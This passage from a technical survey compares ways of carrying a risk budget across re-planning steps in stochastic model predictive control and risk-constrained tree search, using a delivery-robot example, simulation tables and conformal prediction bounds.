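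The obvious objection is that risk accumulates when the limit is renewed at each step. An agent allowed a 1% risk at each of 100 steps can have a 63% chance of failing at least once. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) argues that limits on single time points give no guarantee for the whole trajectory. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds that even when a limit covers the entire planning window, the actual risk of the re-planning system is hard to assess. Fiacchini and colleagues also set limits stage by stage and leave mission-wide limits to future work.

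Defenders of stagewise limits can reply that the limits are meant to keep violations rare, not to promise a mission without any. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013) prove a guarantee of this kind in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*. Suppose that, whatever state the system has reached, the probability that its next state violates the constraint is at most ε. The expected number of violations over T steps is the sum of the violation probabilities at each step, so it is at most εT, and the expected share of steps in violation is at most ε for a mission of any length. They also prove that in an endless run the actual share settles at or below ε with probability 1. Violations may be correlated, since the proof requires only that the limit hold afresh from every state the system reaches, which is what a reset provides.

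In their simulation, the system violated its constraints in 9.87% of 10,000 steps. The operators had asked for a rate of at most 10%, and the controller used almost all of that allowance to reduce costs. Earlier methods of the same kind violated the constraints in only about 0.05% of steps, which left most of the allowance unused. A run with 987 violations would be a failure under a mission-wide limit, but Schildbach and colleagues have in mind systems such as buildings, where the temperature may occasionally leave the comfort range, and wind turbines, whose blades wear out early only if high stresses occur too often.

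The same averaging argument applies to robust-stochastic MPC, because its limit holds at each step given the previous state. It also applies to the scheme of Fiacchini and colleagues, except that whenever the planner has widened the constraints, the rate refers to the widened region. In *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, Shi and Jones (2025) adjust how cautious the controller is according to the violations it has measured so far. Their bound on the average rate holds even if the disturbance model is inaccurate. The controller keeps a record of past violations, but not of past risks that didn't lead to a violation.

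A limit on the rate of violations makes sense only if the system can recover from them. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) separates reversible violations, such as a building being three degrees too warm in summer, from catastrophic ones. After a robot crashes, there are no later steps to average over. The robots that CERT-Replan steers through crowds and the one trapped underground with a failing battery cannot recover from a violation either, so a low rate of violations per step does not justify renewing their risk limit at every decision.

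## Second view: keep the guarantee given at the start

The delivery robot's operators accepted a 1% risk before it set out, and the plan they approved already allowed for a busy corridor. On the second view, that approval still stands if the corridor turns out to be busy. The robot should use what it observes to drive better, but it doesn't need new approval to continue, and its risk budget doesn't reset to 1% if the corridor is quiet.

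Hewing and colleagues built this view into a control method called indirect feedback. For each time step k, the method guarantees

Pr(the state at step k is safe, given the state at the start) ≥ p,

where p is the required probability. The guarantee holds however often the agent re-plans. It also covers noise that has no maximum size or is correlated over time, as long as the system is linear and the designer knows the noise's mean and covariance.

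### A nominal path that is never reset

Suppose the robot drives beside a painted line that marks off a walkway. At each step, wheel slip moves it sideways by a Gaussian random distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The operators allow it a 1% chance of being over the line at each step.

As in the scheme of Fiacchini and colleagues, the controller splits the robot's distance from the line, x, into a nominal distance z and an error e = x − z. At each step the planner chooses a sideways move v, and a fixed feedback rule corrects half of the current error. With w for the noise,

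next x = x + v − e/2 + w

next z = z + v.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

next e = e/2 + w.

The planned move v no longer appears, so the error depends only on the noise and the feedback rule, and the designer can work out its distribution before the robot leaves. Its standard deviation is 10 cm after one step and 11.2 cm after two, and levels off at about 11.5 cm. A Gaussian error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations in a given direction 1% of the time, so the nominal path must stay at least 23.3 cm from the line at step 1, 26.0 cm at step 2 and 26.9 cm in the long run. If the designer knew only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality would require ten standard deviations, or about 115 cm in the long run.

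During the mission, the planner repeats the same routine at every step:

1. It starts the nominal path from the point where its previous plan put it, even if the robot is somewhere else.
2. It considers only nominal paths that respect the margins for the steps ahead.
3. Among these, it picks the path with the lowest expected cost, predicted from the robot's measured position.
4. It applies the first planned move plus the feedback correction.

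The measured position affects the cost and the correction but not the safety check, so Hewing and colleagues call the feedback indirect. The margins are also tied to fixed points in the mission. A planner that started afresh from the measured position at step 50 would require a margin of only 23.3 cm at step 51, whereas indirect feedback still requires 26.9 cm.

### Why an acceptable plan always exists

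No noise enters the nominal path, so after each move it is exactly where the plan put it. The margin for step 51 is the same whether the planner looks it up at step 30 or step 50, so the rest of the old plan passes the new check. A receding horizon also adds a step at the end. Hewing and colleagues require every nominal path to finish in a region where a simple rule can keep it for good, even with the largest margin that any step needs, so one more step under that rule always passes. The planner would still have an acceptable plan if a disturbance threw the robot two metres over the line.

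The robot can be over the line at step 50 only if its error towards the line is larger than the nominal distance, which is at least 26.9 cm. The chance of such an error was 1% when the robot set out, and re-planning can't change it, because the planned moves don't affect the error.

In a nonlinear system, the planned actions affect the error. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, replace the fixed error distribution with regions that contain the state with the required probability whatever actions the planner chooses. They also prove that, for a mission with a fixed end, re-planning never raises the expected cost of the whole mission above that of the first plan. The old plan stays acceptable at every step, so the planner switches only when another plan has a lower expected cost.

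### The original experiments

Hewing and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that starts 10 units from its target. At each step, the cart's speed had to have at least an 80% probability of staying within 3 units per step in either direction. They compared indirect feedback with a version that ignored measurements when it chose the nominal path, and with an older "direct feedback" rule that resets the nominal path to the measured state whenever an acceptable plan exists from there. They then repeated the test with a motor only a fifth as strong as the planner assumed, and added a version with soft constraints, which penalizes a plan if the cart's expected state would breach the margins.

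| Version | Cost, correct model | Highest violation rate at any step | Cost, weak motor | Highest violation rate at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements ignored in planning | 10.41 | 10.3% | 130.10 | 21.7% |
| Indirect feedback | 7.76 | 8.0% | 91.22 | 19.8% |
| Indirect feedback with soft constraints | not tested | not tested | 116.87 | 11.3% |
| Direct feedback | 7.71 | 6.9% | 145.68 | 11.0% |

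With the correct model, using measurements in the cost function reduced the cart's cost by about 25%. Indirect feedback did almost as well as direct feedback, which needs stronger assumptions about the noise for its strict guarantee. Violation rates were all far below the permitted 20%. One reason is that the margin allows for errors in both directions, while a cart heading for its target is usually close to only one of the two speed limits.

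The second example was a building with four rooms, whose temperatures had to stay between 20 and 23.5 °C with at least 90% probability. The noise was the outside temperature, which is strongly correlated over time, since one cold hour usually follows another. In the simulated run that Hewing and colleagues show, the controller kept the rooms within the limits. One run can't test a 90% guarantee, but it shows that the method can handle correlated noise with margins that change over time.

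### Limits that take severity into account

A limit on the probability of crossing a line treats a robot 1 cm over it the same as one a metre over. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* extends indirect feedback to risk measures that depend on how bad the violations are. The best known is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. With a 1% level, the robot's average position in the worst 1% of cases must be on the right side of the line. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is a stricter measure that is never lower than CVaR.

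For Gaussian noise, each measure multiplies the error's standard deviation by a different number. At the 1% level, the factor is 2.33 for a plain probability limit, 2.67 for CVaR and 3.03 for EVaR. The robot's long-run margin would rise from 26.9 cm to 30.8 cm with CVaR or 35.0 cm with EVaR.

The safety proof carries over because it requires only two properties of a risk measure. Shifting every outcome by a fixed amount must shift the risk by the same amount, and making outcomes worse must never lower the risk. The designer can then calculate the risk of the error in advance and leave that much room around the nominal path. In 15,000 simulated runs of a voltage converter, the controller met its limit under every measure tested. The limits concerned the worst 40% of outcomes, though, so the test gives little evidence about rare, extreme ones.

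Margins computed in advance are reliable only if the noise model is accurate. In *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026) simulated a quadrotor flying into the corner between a wall and the floor. The planner assumed that the noise averaged zero, but a steady wind pushed the quadrotor towards both surfaces. The limit was on CVaR at the 20% level, which meant that the average of the worst fifth of flights could not be past the wall. In one scenario, standard indirect feedback left a margin of 0.10 m from the wall, and after four seconds about 12% of flights were past the wall at any given time. That would have satisfied a plain 20% limit on the probability of crossing the wall, but the worst fifth of flights averaged about 1 cm past it, which broke the CVaR limit.

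Sun and colleagues instead compute margins that hold for every noise distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a set distance of the assumed ones. The margin from the wall grew to 0.45 m, and no flight crossed it after the first four seconds. The cost was 17–18% higher than with standard indirect feedback. A controller given the true mean and covariance met the limit with less than 2% added cost, so most of the increase came from uncertainty about the wind. Unlike the original method, the new guarantee also requires the noise to be independent from step to step.

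Designers often have to estimate the noise from a small sample. *Stochastic MPC with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Mark and Liu, 2020) does this for the noise and feedback rule of the cart example, where the correct margin is 1.53. A margin taken directly from 30 samples was large enough only 46% of the time, and one taken from 400 samples only 58%. Reaching 99% required widening the margin to 2.67 with 30 samples or 1.80 with 400. The 2.67 margin left the controller with no acceptable plan, even at the start.

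### Each step or the whole mission

The original guarantee is stagewise, meaning that it limits the chance of a violation at each step separately. If the robot's nominal path stays 27 cm from the line for 100 steps, the chance of being over the line is just under 1% at each step, but the robot crosses at least once in more than half of missions. Indirect feedback prevents the margins from restarting, but it doesn't by itself turn the stagewise limit into a mission-wide one.

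Dividing a mission-wide limit of 1% equally among the 100 steps widens the margin from 27 cm to 43 cm if the noise is Gaussian. If the designer knows only the variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 100 standard deviations, which is more than 11 metres.

*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* avoids this by setting the margins for the whole trajectory at once. The designer generates many complete error trajectories from samples of the noise and scores each one by its largest deviation, measured against the usual spread at that step. The designer then finds a score that a new trajectory will stay within with the required probability, and sets the margins to cover every deviation up to that score. The planned moves don't affect the error, so the real error trajectory comes from the same distribution as the samples. The robot can therefore re-plan at every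 step without changing the chance that its error ever exceeds the margins.

The method was tested on an inverted pendulum with a 10% limit on the probability of any violation in 100 steps. The margins covered 92.3% of new error trajectories, close to the 90% required. The pendulum stayed within its limits in 99% of runs because its target was well inside them. Combining Chebyshev's inequality with the union bound would have required margins of 49 standard deviations, according to the formula in the same paper. In a separate comparison with identical margins, re-planning reduced the average cost by only 1.9% relative to a single plan made at the start.

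### What the safety check ignores

Fiacchini and colleagues' objection to planning from a fictitious state applies to indirect feedback. Suppose the robot's nominal path stays at 27 cm, but at step 1 the robot slips 20 cm towards the line and ends up 7 cm away. The nominal path still passes the check for step 2, which requires 26.0 cm. The feedback rule corrects half of the error, so the robot's expected distance at step 2 is 17 cm, and its chance of being over the line is about 4.5%. The guarantee still holds, because the risk averaged over everything that could have happened at step 1 is 0.8%. But the people on the walkway now face a risk more than four times the limit, and the safety check does not respond to it.

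Defenders of indirect feedback can answer that the planner does respond, because it can move the nominal path out to 37 cm if the cost function penalises any departure from 27 cm. The robot's expected distance at step 2 is then 27 cm, and the risk falls to about 0.35%. Neither the feasibility proof nor the safety proof depends on the cost function, so the designer can add any penalty without weakening the guarantee. Hewing and colleagues suggest soft constraints for this reason. With the weak motor, these cut the highest violation rate from 19.8% to 11.3%, though the cost rose by 28%. This is a good answer in practice, but it gives the operators no new guarantee. How far the risk falls after a bad slip depends on how heavily the designer weights safety against other objectives, and the method doesn't limit the risk that remains.

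Ignoring the measured position can also make the robot too cautious. If it slips 20 cm away from the line instead, its expected distance at step 2 is 37 cm. Returning to 27 cm would again carry a risk of only 0.35%, but the planner would have to move the nominal path to 17 cm, and it can move the path only 1 cm closer to the line without violating the margin.

Köhler and colleagues show that this caution matters most when the required probability is close to 100%. They propose a compromise for disturbances with a known maximum size. Every M steps, the planner resets the nominal path to the measured state. The planner treats the first M disturbances as random and assumes the worst case for later ones. The method is the same as the robust-stochastic method when M = 1 and the same as indirect feedback when M is infinite. In their simulations, intermediate values of M gave results between the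 two.

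## Third view: carry forward only the risk that remains

The delivery robot set out with a 1% risk limit and has run a 0.4% risk by the time it reaches step 50. On the third view, any new plan it makes there has to fit within what is left of the limit. Suppose an agent has a budget d and takes an action that fails with probability p. If it survives and then runs a further risk r, its total risk is

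p + (1 − p)r.

The total must not exceed d, so a surviving agent may still take a risk of at most

(d − p)/(1 − p).

This is the remaining budget. For the robot, it comes to (1% − 0.4%)/99.6%, or about 0.602%. After the next action, the robot applies the formula again, with 0.602% in place of d.

Counting robots gives the same figure. The operators accepted 1,000 failures among 100,000 robots. By step 50, 400 have failed, which leaves 600 accepted failures among the 99,600 survivors, or 0.602%.

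The racing car that used its whole 10% limit on the first of two sharp curves has none left for the second, so it has to slow down there, which keeps its total risk at 10%. Similarly, an agent that re-plans before each of 100 steps and always divides its remaining budget evenly among the steps ahead runs a total risk of 1%, compared with 5.1% when the budget is reset at every step.

### Why survival earns no refund

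A robot that reaches the corridor intact does not get its full 1% back, because the operators' limit also covers the 400 robots that followed the same plan and failed on the way. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a coin flip. A 50/50 gamble that costs C if lost adds at least C/2 to a plan's expected cost, however the coin lands.

As a result, two robots in the same place with the same view of the corridor can have different budgets. One that started its mission there has 1%, while one that came from the depot has 0.602%. People in the corridor face the same danger from both, and a supporter of the first view could object on those grounds. But the operators set the limit for a whole mission, and the second robot's mission began 50 steps earlier. Carrying forward the remaining budget keeps risk within the operators' agreed limit across many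 missions, but the budget doesn't measure how much danger is tolerable at a particular moment.

### Dividing the remainder between good and bad news

The robot's 0.602% risk limit has to hold only on average over what it might see at step 50. A quiet and a busy corridor are equally likely, so the risks in the two cases can add up to twice the limit, or 1.205%. The original plan carries 0.2% in one case and 1.0% in the other, so it fits. It would fail if each case had to meet the limit separately.

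The robot can also choose a different split. If it knows of a detour that reduces the risk in a busy corridor to 0.5%, it can plan to take the detour there and drive faster in a quiet corridor, at a risk of up to 0.705%.

The robot has to settle the split before it looks at the corridor. Otherwise, if it finds the corridor quiet, it could take the 0.705% risk, reasoning that it would have used the detour had the corridor been busy. If it finds the corridor busy, it could skip the detour and take the 1.0% risk, reasoning that it would have driven carefully had the corridor been quiet. Either choice would be fine in a plan that took the safer option in the other case, but making both brings the total risk to about 1.25%.

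The agent therefore needs a record of how much risk it has assigned to every state it might reach. A complete plan already contains that record, because it determines the risk from each of those states.

### The old plan as record and fallback

Wang and Gros build their re-planning rule on this fact. At each step, the agent measures its state and computes the probability that its old plan would complete the mission safely from there. A new plan is acceptable if its probability of success is at least γ times that of the old plan, where the designer fixes γ between 0 and 1 in advance for that step. With γ = 1, the new plan must be at least as safe as continuing with the old one.

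If the first plan is safe with probability S₀ and the mission has N steps, the rule guarantees a mission-wide safety of at least

S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_{N−1}.

The proof follows the agent's behaviour through one change of plan at a time:

1. Before the change at step k, imagine that the agent would follow its old plan to the end. This gives it some probability of completing the whole mission safely.
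2. Changing the plan at step k doesn't affect anything the agent did earlier, so it reaches each possible state at step k with the same probability as before.
3. From each of those states, the new plan is at least γₖ times as likely to finish safely as the old one.
4. Averaged over all the states, with missions that have already failed counted as zero, the probability of a safe mission is therefore at least γₖ times what it was before the change.
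5. Each later change multiplies the bound by one more factor. After the last change, the bound applies to the actions that the agent has really carried out.

The guarantee therefore carries over from each plan to the next, which it doesn't after a reset. The old plan also always passes the new check, because no factor is greater than 1. The agent can therefore keep following it whenever the search finds nothing better, even if disturbances have no maximum size.

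The factors multiply the probability of safety, so a factor close to 1 can still allow a large increase in risk. In the quiet corridor, the robot's old plan is 99.8% safe. A factor of 0.99 would lower the required safety to 98.8% and raise the permitted risk from 0.2% to 1.2%.

The delivery robot has almost no room for such increases, because its first plan already uses nearly the whole limit. In a quiet corridor it may look for a quicker route, but only one with a risk of about 0.2%. To let it take more risk later, the operators have to start it on a safer plan. With a first plan of 0.5% risk, the factors could multiply to about 0.995. The robot could then add roughly half a percentage point of risk at a single re-check, or about 0.005 percentage points at each of 99 re-checks.

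The rule also discards unused risk. Suppose the robot finds the corridor busy and switches to the 0.5% detour. The next check will compare any new plan with the detour's 0.5%, not the original plan's 1.0%, so the robot cannot use the 0.5 percentage points it saved later in the mission.

### A cart that hardly used its budget

Wang and Gros tested the rule on a simulated cart that had position and velocity limits and 11 steps to move from position −8 towards 0. The first plan had to be 98% safe, and each of the ten later factors was 0.99. The guaranteed probability of success for the whole mission was therefore 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰, or 88.63%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 0.12% failed, about a hundredth of the 11.37% that the guarantee allowed.

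Much of this caution came from how the planner checked its plans. Under Wang and Gros's formula, it drew several thousand random noise sequences at each re-check and looked for a plan that stayed safe in all of them. A plan that passes this test is usually much safer than required, and the next check measured new plans against it. Because the old plan was almost certain to succeed, a factor of 0.99 meant that each new plan had to be about 99% safe, although the mission as a whole needed only 88.63%. The guarantee held, but the cart took too little risk to test it much.

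### What the rule requires

The agent can evaluate its old plan only if that plan covers every step to the end of the mission. The mission must therefore have a fixed end, and the agent can't use a receding horizon shorter than the mission. Wang and Gros leave shorter horizons to future work.

The agent must also be able to compute the old plan's risk from the present state. Wang and Gros estimate it by running simulations at every re-check, which takes many runs when the risk is small. The robot would need about 50,000 runs to estimate a 0.2% risk with a typical error of a tenth of that risk.

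For small enough problems, a designer can compute the remaining safety for every state in advance. In their later paper on dynamic programming, Wang and Gros do this by working backwards from the last step and, at each state, averaging over the states that could follow it.

Finding the best plan is harder than finding an acceptable one. Wang and Gros show that an exact solution exists if the planner carries an extra state variable, but this variable is itself a function, because before each action the planner must assign a share of the budget to every state that might come next. The delivery robot needs only two numbers, one for quiet and one for busy, but an agent whose position varies continuously needs a value for every possible position. In the same paper, they describe their original re-planning scheme as tentative.

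A simpler approach is to penalize each step spent outside the safe region. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) adds a penalty λ for each such step and computes the plan with the lowest expected cost, penalties included. It then adjusts λ until the expected number of violations fits the limit, which usually takes 10 to 30 rounds. By the union bound, the mission-wide risk is no higher than the expected number of violations. The resulting table gives the best action for every state, so even a spacecraft with a slow computer can use it. The paper's simulations of a Mars landing used real terrain data and four million states at each time step.

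The penalty λ also determines how the agent divides risk between good and bad news, because the agent takes a risk only where the benefit exceeds the penalty. If the agent re-plans midway with the same model and the same λ, it gets the same plan. If it instead chooses a new λ to meet the original limit from its present state, it resets its risk budget.

Space missions already include checks of the risk that remains. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A threshold like this limits the risk of a whole mission only if whoever set it had already allowed for the risks of the launch and the journey.

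### Dividing the budget among steps

A remaining budget of 0.602% does not tell the robot where to use it over the last 50 steps. Risk allocation, the method that leaves a racing driver a thin margin at the corner and a wide one on the straight, answers that question. Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, carry it out in rounds:

1. The planner gives every step an equal share, converts each share into a safety margin, and finds the cheapest path that respects the margins.
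2. Where the path stays clear of its margin, the planner reduces that step's share towards the risk the path really runs there.
3. It divides the freed risk equally among the steps where the path touches its margin, which makes those margins narrower.
4. It finds the cheapest path again, and repeats the process until the cost stops falling.

The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because the old path is still allowed after the second step. That path wasn't using the risk that the planner took away, and the narrower margins only add options.

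Ono and Williams compared methods on 237 random problems with a 5% risk limit over ten steps. Their algorithm's plans failed 3.8% of the time and took a third of a second to compute on average. An older method based on ellipsoids produced plans that failed less than 0.001% of the time but needed almost four times as much control effort. A sampling method needed about as much control effort as their algorithm but took 212 seconds.

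Ono and colleagues extended the approach to routes with obstacles and flexible schedules in a planner called p-Sulu. With a 1% risk limit and a randomly placed obstacle, its path-planning algorithm produced plans that averaged 0.96% risk. Dividing the limit into equal shares produced plans that averaged 0.022% risk, with a 9% higher value of the objective being minimized. The 0.96% is surprisingly close to the limit for a method that relies on the union bound, but the missions had only ten widely spaced steps, so the sum probably counted few failures twice.

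The size of the risk budget can change the route. In another test, the vehicle could go through a narrow gap or around an obstacle. p-Sulu chose the gap under a 10% risk limit, at a cost of 1.21, but went around under a 1% limit, at a cost of 3.64. An agent that has used most of its budget can therefore be left with a much higher-cost route than one whose budget has just been reset.

The p-Sulu planner fixes each step's share of the risk budget before departure. It took between one and six and a half minutes to plan flights for a small passenger aircraft, and Ono and colleagues leave real-time use to future work. An agent that re-plans along the way could still track its remaining budget, but it would have to deduct each action's risk as it stands when the agent takes that action. For example, if a step had a 0.01% share at the start, but a slip has since brought the robot close to a wall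 and raised the risk of its next action to 0.2%, the robot must deduct 0.2%.

This account keeps the whole mission within its limit because the mission's risk equals the sum of these charges, averaged over everything that might happen. If the robot never lets the sum exceed 1%, the average can't exceed 1%. The method works with any planner, but it gives the robot the same remaining budget whether the news is good or bad, so a robot that finds the corridor busy may have no plan that fits within that budget.

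### RAlph and the coin flip

Planners often use Monte Carlo tree search when an agent chooses among discrete actions, such as moves in a maze. The planner simulates possible futures from the current state, arranges them in a tree and concentrates on the most promising branches. After each real action, it keeps the branch that matches what happened and searches again from there, so it needs a rule for passing the remaining risk budget down the tree.

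*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner of this kind called RAlph. RAlph predicts the payoff and risk from each state using a table learned from earlier runs. It then solves an optimisation problem over its search tree to find the action probabilities that give the highest predicted payoff while keeping the predicted risk within the limit.

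In their example, the limit is 0.6, and the agent takes an action that destroys it half the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. If r is the risk it runs after surviving, the limit requires

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × r ≤ 0.6,

so r can be at most 0.2. The remaining-budget formula gives the same answer, (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5). A second flip would carry a risk of 0.5 and no longer fits. With a fresh limit of 0.6 each time, the agent could keep flipping, and its chance of being destroyed within three flips would be 87.5%.

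RAlph can also choose at random. With a risk of 0.2 left and a safe alternative available, the agent could flip the coin with 40% probability, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It then has to accept the draw, because if it drew the safe action and could draw once more at the same odds, its overall chance of flipping the coin would rise to 64% and its risk to 0.32.

To update the limit after a real action, RAlph has to estimate how much risk the other possible outcomes would have contributed. In the experiments, it assumed the agent would have taken the safest available course after each of them. This can allocate the same risk twice. Suppose the delivery robot could get its risk down to 0.1% in either corridor. If it finds a quiet corridor, it assumes it would have run only a 0.1% risk in a busy one and allows itself the remaining 1.105%. If it finds a busy corridor, it makes the same assumption about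 a quiet one. Its total risk could then reach 1.5%, more than the 1.4% that a full reset allows.

RAlph nevertheless stayed within its limits in the tests. Brázdil and colleagues compared it with their own version of an earlier planner, RAMCP, which considers risk only when choosing an action, not while building the tree. Each planner had up to an hour to complete 1,000 runs of each task. The tasks were to guide a robot through mazes with traps to collect gold, and to build up an agent's wealth from a small start without losing it all.

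| Task | Risk limit | Failures with RAMCP | Failures with RAlph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maze, 20 states | 10% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Larger maze, 1,136 states | 10% | 64.9% | 0.1% |
| Wealth task, 50 levels | 5% | 23.4% | 3.5% |
| Wealth task, 200 levels | 5% | ran out of time | 0.7% |

RAMCP's 64.9% failure rate is probably due more to poor search than to a faulty budget update. In the same maze with a risk limit of zero, the robot had no budget to miscalculate, but RAMCP still failed 65.1% of the time. With five times as many simulations per decision and a 10% limit, its failure rate fell to 41.1%. Brázdil and colleagues attribute the failures to RAMCP's slowness in finding good plans. They also acknowledge that RAlph has no formal guarantee, because its decisions depend on learned predictions.

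In one maze, a direct move could make the robot slip into a trap, so it could reach the gold without risk only by relying on chance. With a risk limit of zero and some tuning, RAlph learned to circle through four safe squares until a random slip carried the robot in the right direction.

### What makes an update sound

Kurečka and colleagues argue that RAMCP and another tree-search planner, CC-POMCP, update their budgets in an unsound way. All three of the planners they compare limit the expected cost of a mission. This is the same as limiting the probability of failure if a failure costs 1, ends the mission and is the only thing that costs anything. Kurečka and colleagues' own planner, Threshold UCT, uses an update with two properties:

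- Averaged over the possible outcomes, the cost just incurred plus the new limit is no higher than the old limit.
- If the agent could meet the old limit, it can also meet the new one, whatever the outcome.

RAMCP can violate the average. In one set of tests, its budget often grew so large that it in effect ignored the constraint.

CC-POMCP can set a limit that the agent can't meet. In Kurečka and colleagues' example, the limit is 0.5 and an action leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad one. From the bad state, the agent always incurs a cost of 1. CC-POMCP ignores the outcome when it updates the limit, so the limit stays at 0.5 in both states. In the good state, the agent uses its full 0.5 to gain more reward. The total expected cost is therefore 0.75, the average of 0.5 and 1. A sound update would set the limit at 1 in the bad state and 0 in the good one.

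The delivery robot would have the same problem if it assigned 0.602% to both corridors and had no detour. In a busy corridor it would have to take the 1.0% risk anyway, while in a quiet one it could use the whole 0.602%. The total would be about 1.2%.

Threshold UCT avoids this by keeping a Pareto curve for each branch of the tree, which gives the highest payoff the agent can expect at each level of cost. The planner works back from the ends of the branches to the present, combining the curves of an action's possible outcomes into one curve for the action. Each point on the combined curve comes from one point on each outcome's curve. When the agent acts and sees the outcome, the cost at that outcome's point becomes the new limit.

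The planner therefore uses the curves to split the risk before the agent sees the outcome, allocating more where it brings a larger gain. If driving fast in a quiet corridor saves more time than skipping the detour in a busy one, the robot's best split is a risk of 0.705% if the corridor is quiet and 0.5% if it is busy. The planner also adjusts the limit after a random choice. When it meets a limit of 0.2 by mixing a safe action with the coin flip, it sets the limit to 0 if it draws the safe action and to 0.5 if it draws the flip, then updates the limit again for the outcome.

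If the limit is higher than the cost of any plan worth following, Threshold UCT spreads the surplus over the possible outcomes. It keeps the surplus in case its cost estimates are too low and the agent needs it later. Under Wang and Gros's rule, the agent loses any part of its risk budget that a new plan leaves unused.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some plan meets the limit and Threshold UCT runs enough simulations before each decision, the algorithm's expected cost will exceed the limit by at most a chosen margin, however small. The theorem doesn't give the number of simulations needed in practice.

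They tested the three planners in mazes where a trap could destroy the robot, and on a map of Manhattan where a vehicle accepted maintenance jobs and incurred a penalty for arriving late. They varied the maps, limits and other settings and ran each combination 300 times. The table shows how often the average cost stayed within the limit when the planners had the most planning time.

| Test | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
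|---|---|---|---|
| Small mazes | 78% | 59% | 69% |
| Large mazes | 76% | 77% | 40% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% | 25% |

CC-POMCP refused almost all the jobs in Manhattan, which makes its high score there less impressive. Its payoff was up to ten times lower than Threshold UCT's. The comparison also disadvantages a planner that uses its whole budget, because if its true expected cost is exactly at the limit, its measured average will be above the limit about half the time by chance.

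Kurečka and colleagues therefore also counted the settings in which a statistical test could show that the true cost was no more than 0.05 above the limit. By this measure, Threshold UCT succeeded in all the Manhattan settings, 94% of the large-maze settings and 87% of the small-maze ones. But 0.05 is a wide margin for a limit on failure: it is five times the delivery robot's whole budget. The non-zero limits in the mazes ranged from 15% to 35%, and 300 runs would be too few to check a 1% limit, which allows only three failures. The planners also search in different ways, so the results don't show how much of Threshold UCT's advantage comes from its budget update.

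## Fourth view: one certificate that covers every later check

Suppose the only danger to the delivery robot is a collision with people walking along its route. Before it leaves, its operators establish that, with probability 99%, every forecast it makes of where those people will be, from the first step to the last, will be right to within a stated distance. The robot can then re-plan any number of times. If each new plan keeps at least that distance from the forecast positions, the robot is safe in every mission where all the forecasts are that accurate. Of 100,000 robots, at most about 1,000 will meet someone who strays further than the stated distance from a forecast position, and re-planning can't raise that number.

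On the fourth view, the operators should allocate the whole risk budget at the start to the chance that this one event fails. Every later check relies on the same event, so the checks can be wrong only in the same 1% of missions, whereas after a reset each new certificate can fail in a different set of missions. The robot therefore doesn't need to keep a record of the risk it has already run.

Such a fact is hard to establish about people, whose movements follow no known formula. Conformal prediction establishes it from recorded examples, without a model of how people behave.

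### Ranking past errors

Suppose the operators have recordings of 99 missions that they did not use to build their forecasting program. They run the program on each recording and compute a score, a single number for how wrong the forecasts were. The next mission will produce a hundredth score. If it is the same kind of mission as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100, from smallest to largest. The new score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, which means it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 recorded scores.

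With K recordings and a limit δ, the bound is the recorded score at position

(K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The argument uses only ranks, so it works for any forecasting program and any distribution of errors, though a bad program gets a larger bound. It requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the missions would not change how likely any set of scores is. Independent missions from the same source meet this condition.

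The operators also need enough recordings. With a 1% limit and 99 recordings, the bound is the largest score. With 98 recordings, the formula still requires the 99th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method gives no finite bound.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of recordings that the operators might have collected. About one in 20 sets of 99 recordings gives a bound that covers less than 91% of new missions. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) address this in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* by using a stricter rank. By their formula, operators who want to be 95% sure that their own bound covers at least 95% of missions should take the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th.

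### One score for every forecast

Stamouli and colleagues choose a score that covers every forecast in the mission at once. At each step, their robot forecasts where the pedestrians will be at every step still to come. In a 20-step mission it makes 20 forecasts at the start, 19 one step later and so on, 210 in total. The score of a recorded mission is the largest of its 210 errors, after dividing each error by a scale σ for that pair of times:

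score = largest value of (error of the forecast made at time t for time τ) / σ(t, τ).

The scale is the largest error for the same pair of times in a separate set of training trajectories. Without it, the longest-range forecasts would nearly always determine the score, and the margins one step ahead would be far too wide.

If R is the bound from the ranking, then with the required probability every forecast is right to within R × σ(t, τ).

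Suppose a mission has only three steps and one pedestrian, so the robot makes six forecasts. The scales are 25 cm for forecasts one step ahead, 50 cm for two steps and 90 cm for three. In one of the 99 recordings, the errors are 10, 15 and 5 cm one step ahead, 35 and 20 cm two steps ahead, and 45 cm three steps ahead. The largest ratio of error to scale is 35/50, so this recording scores 0.7. If the 95th smallest of the 99 scores is 0.8, the margins are 20, 40 and 72 cm, and there is at least a 95% chance that all six forecast errors in a new mission will be within them.

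### Any forecast will do

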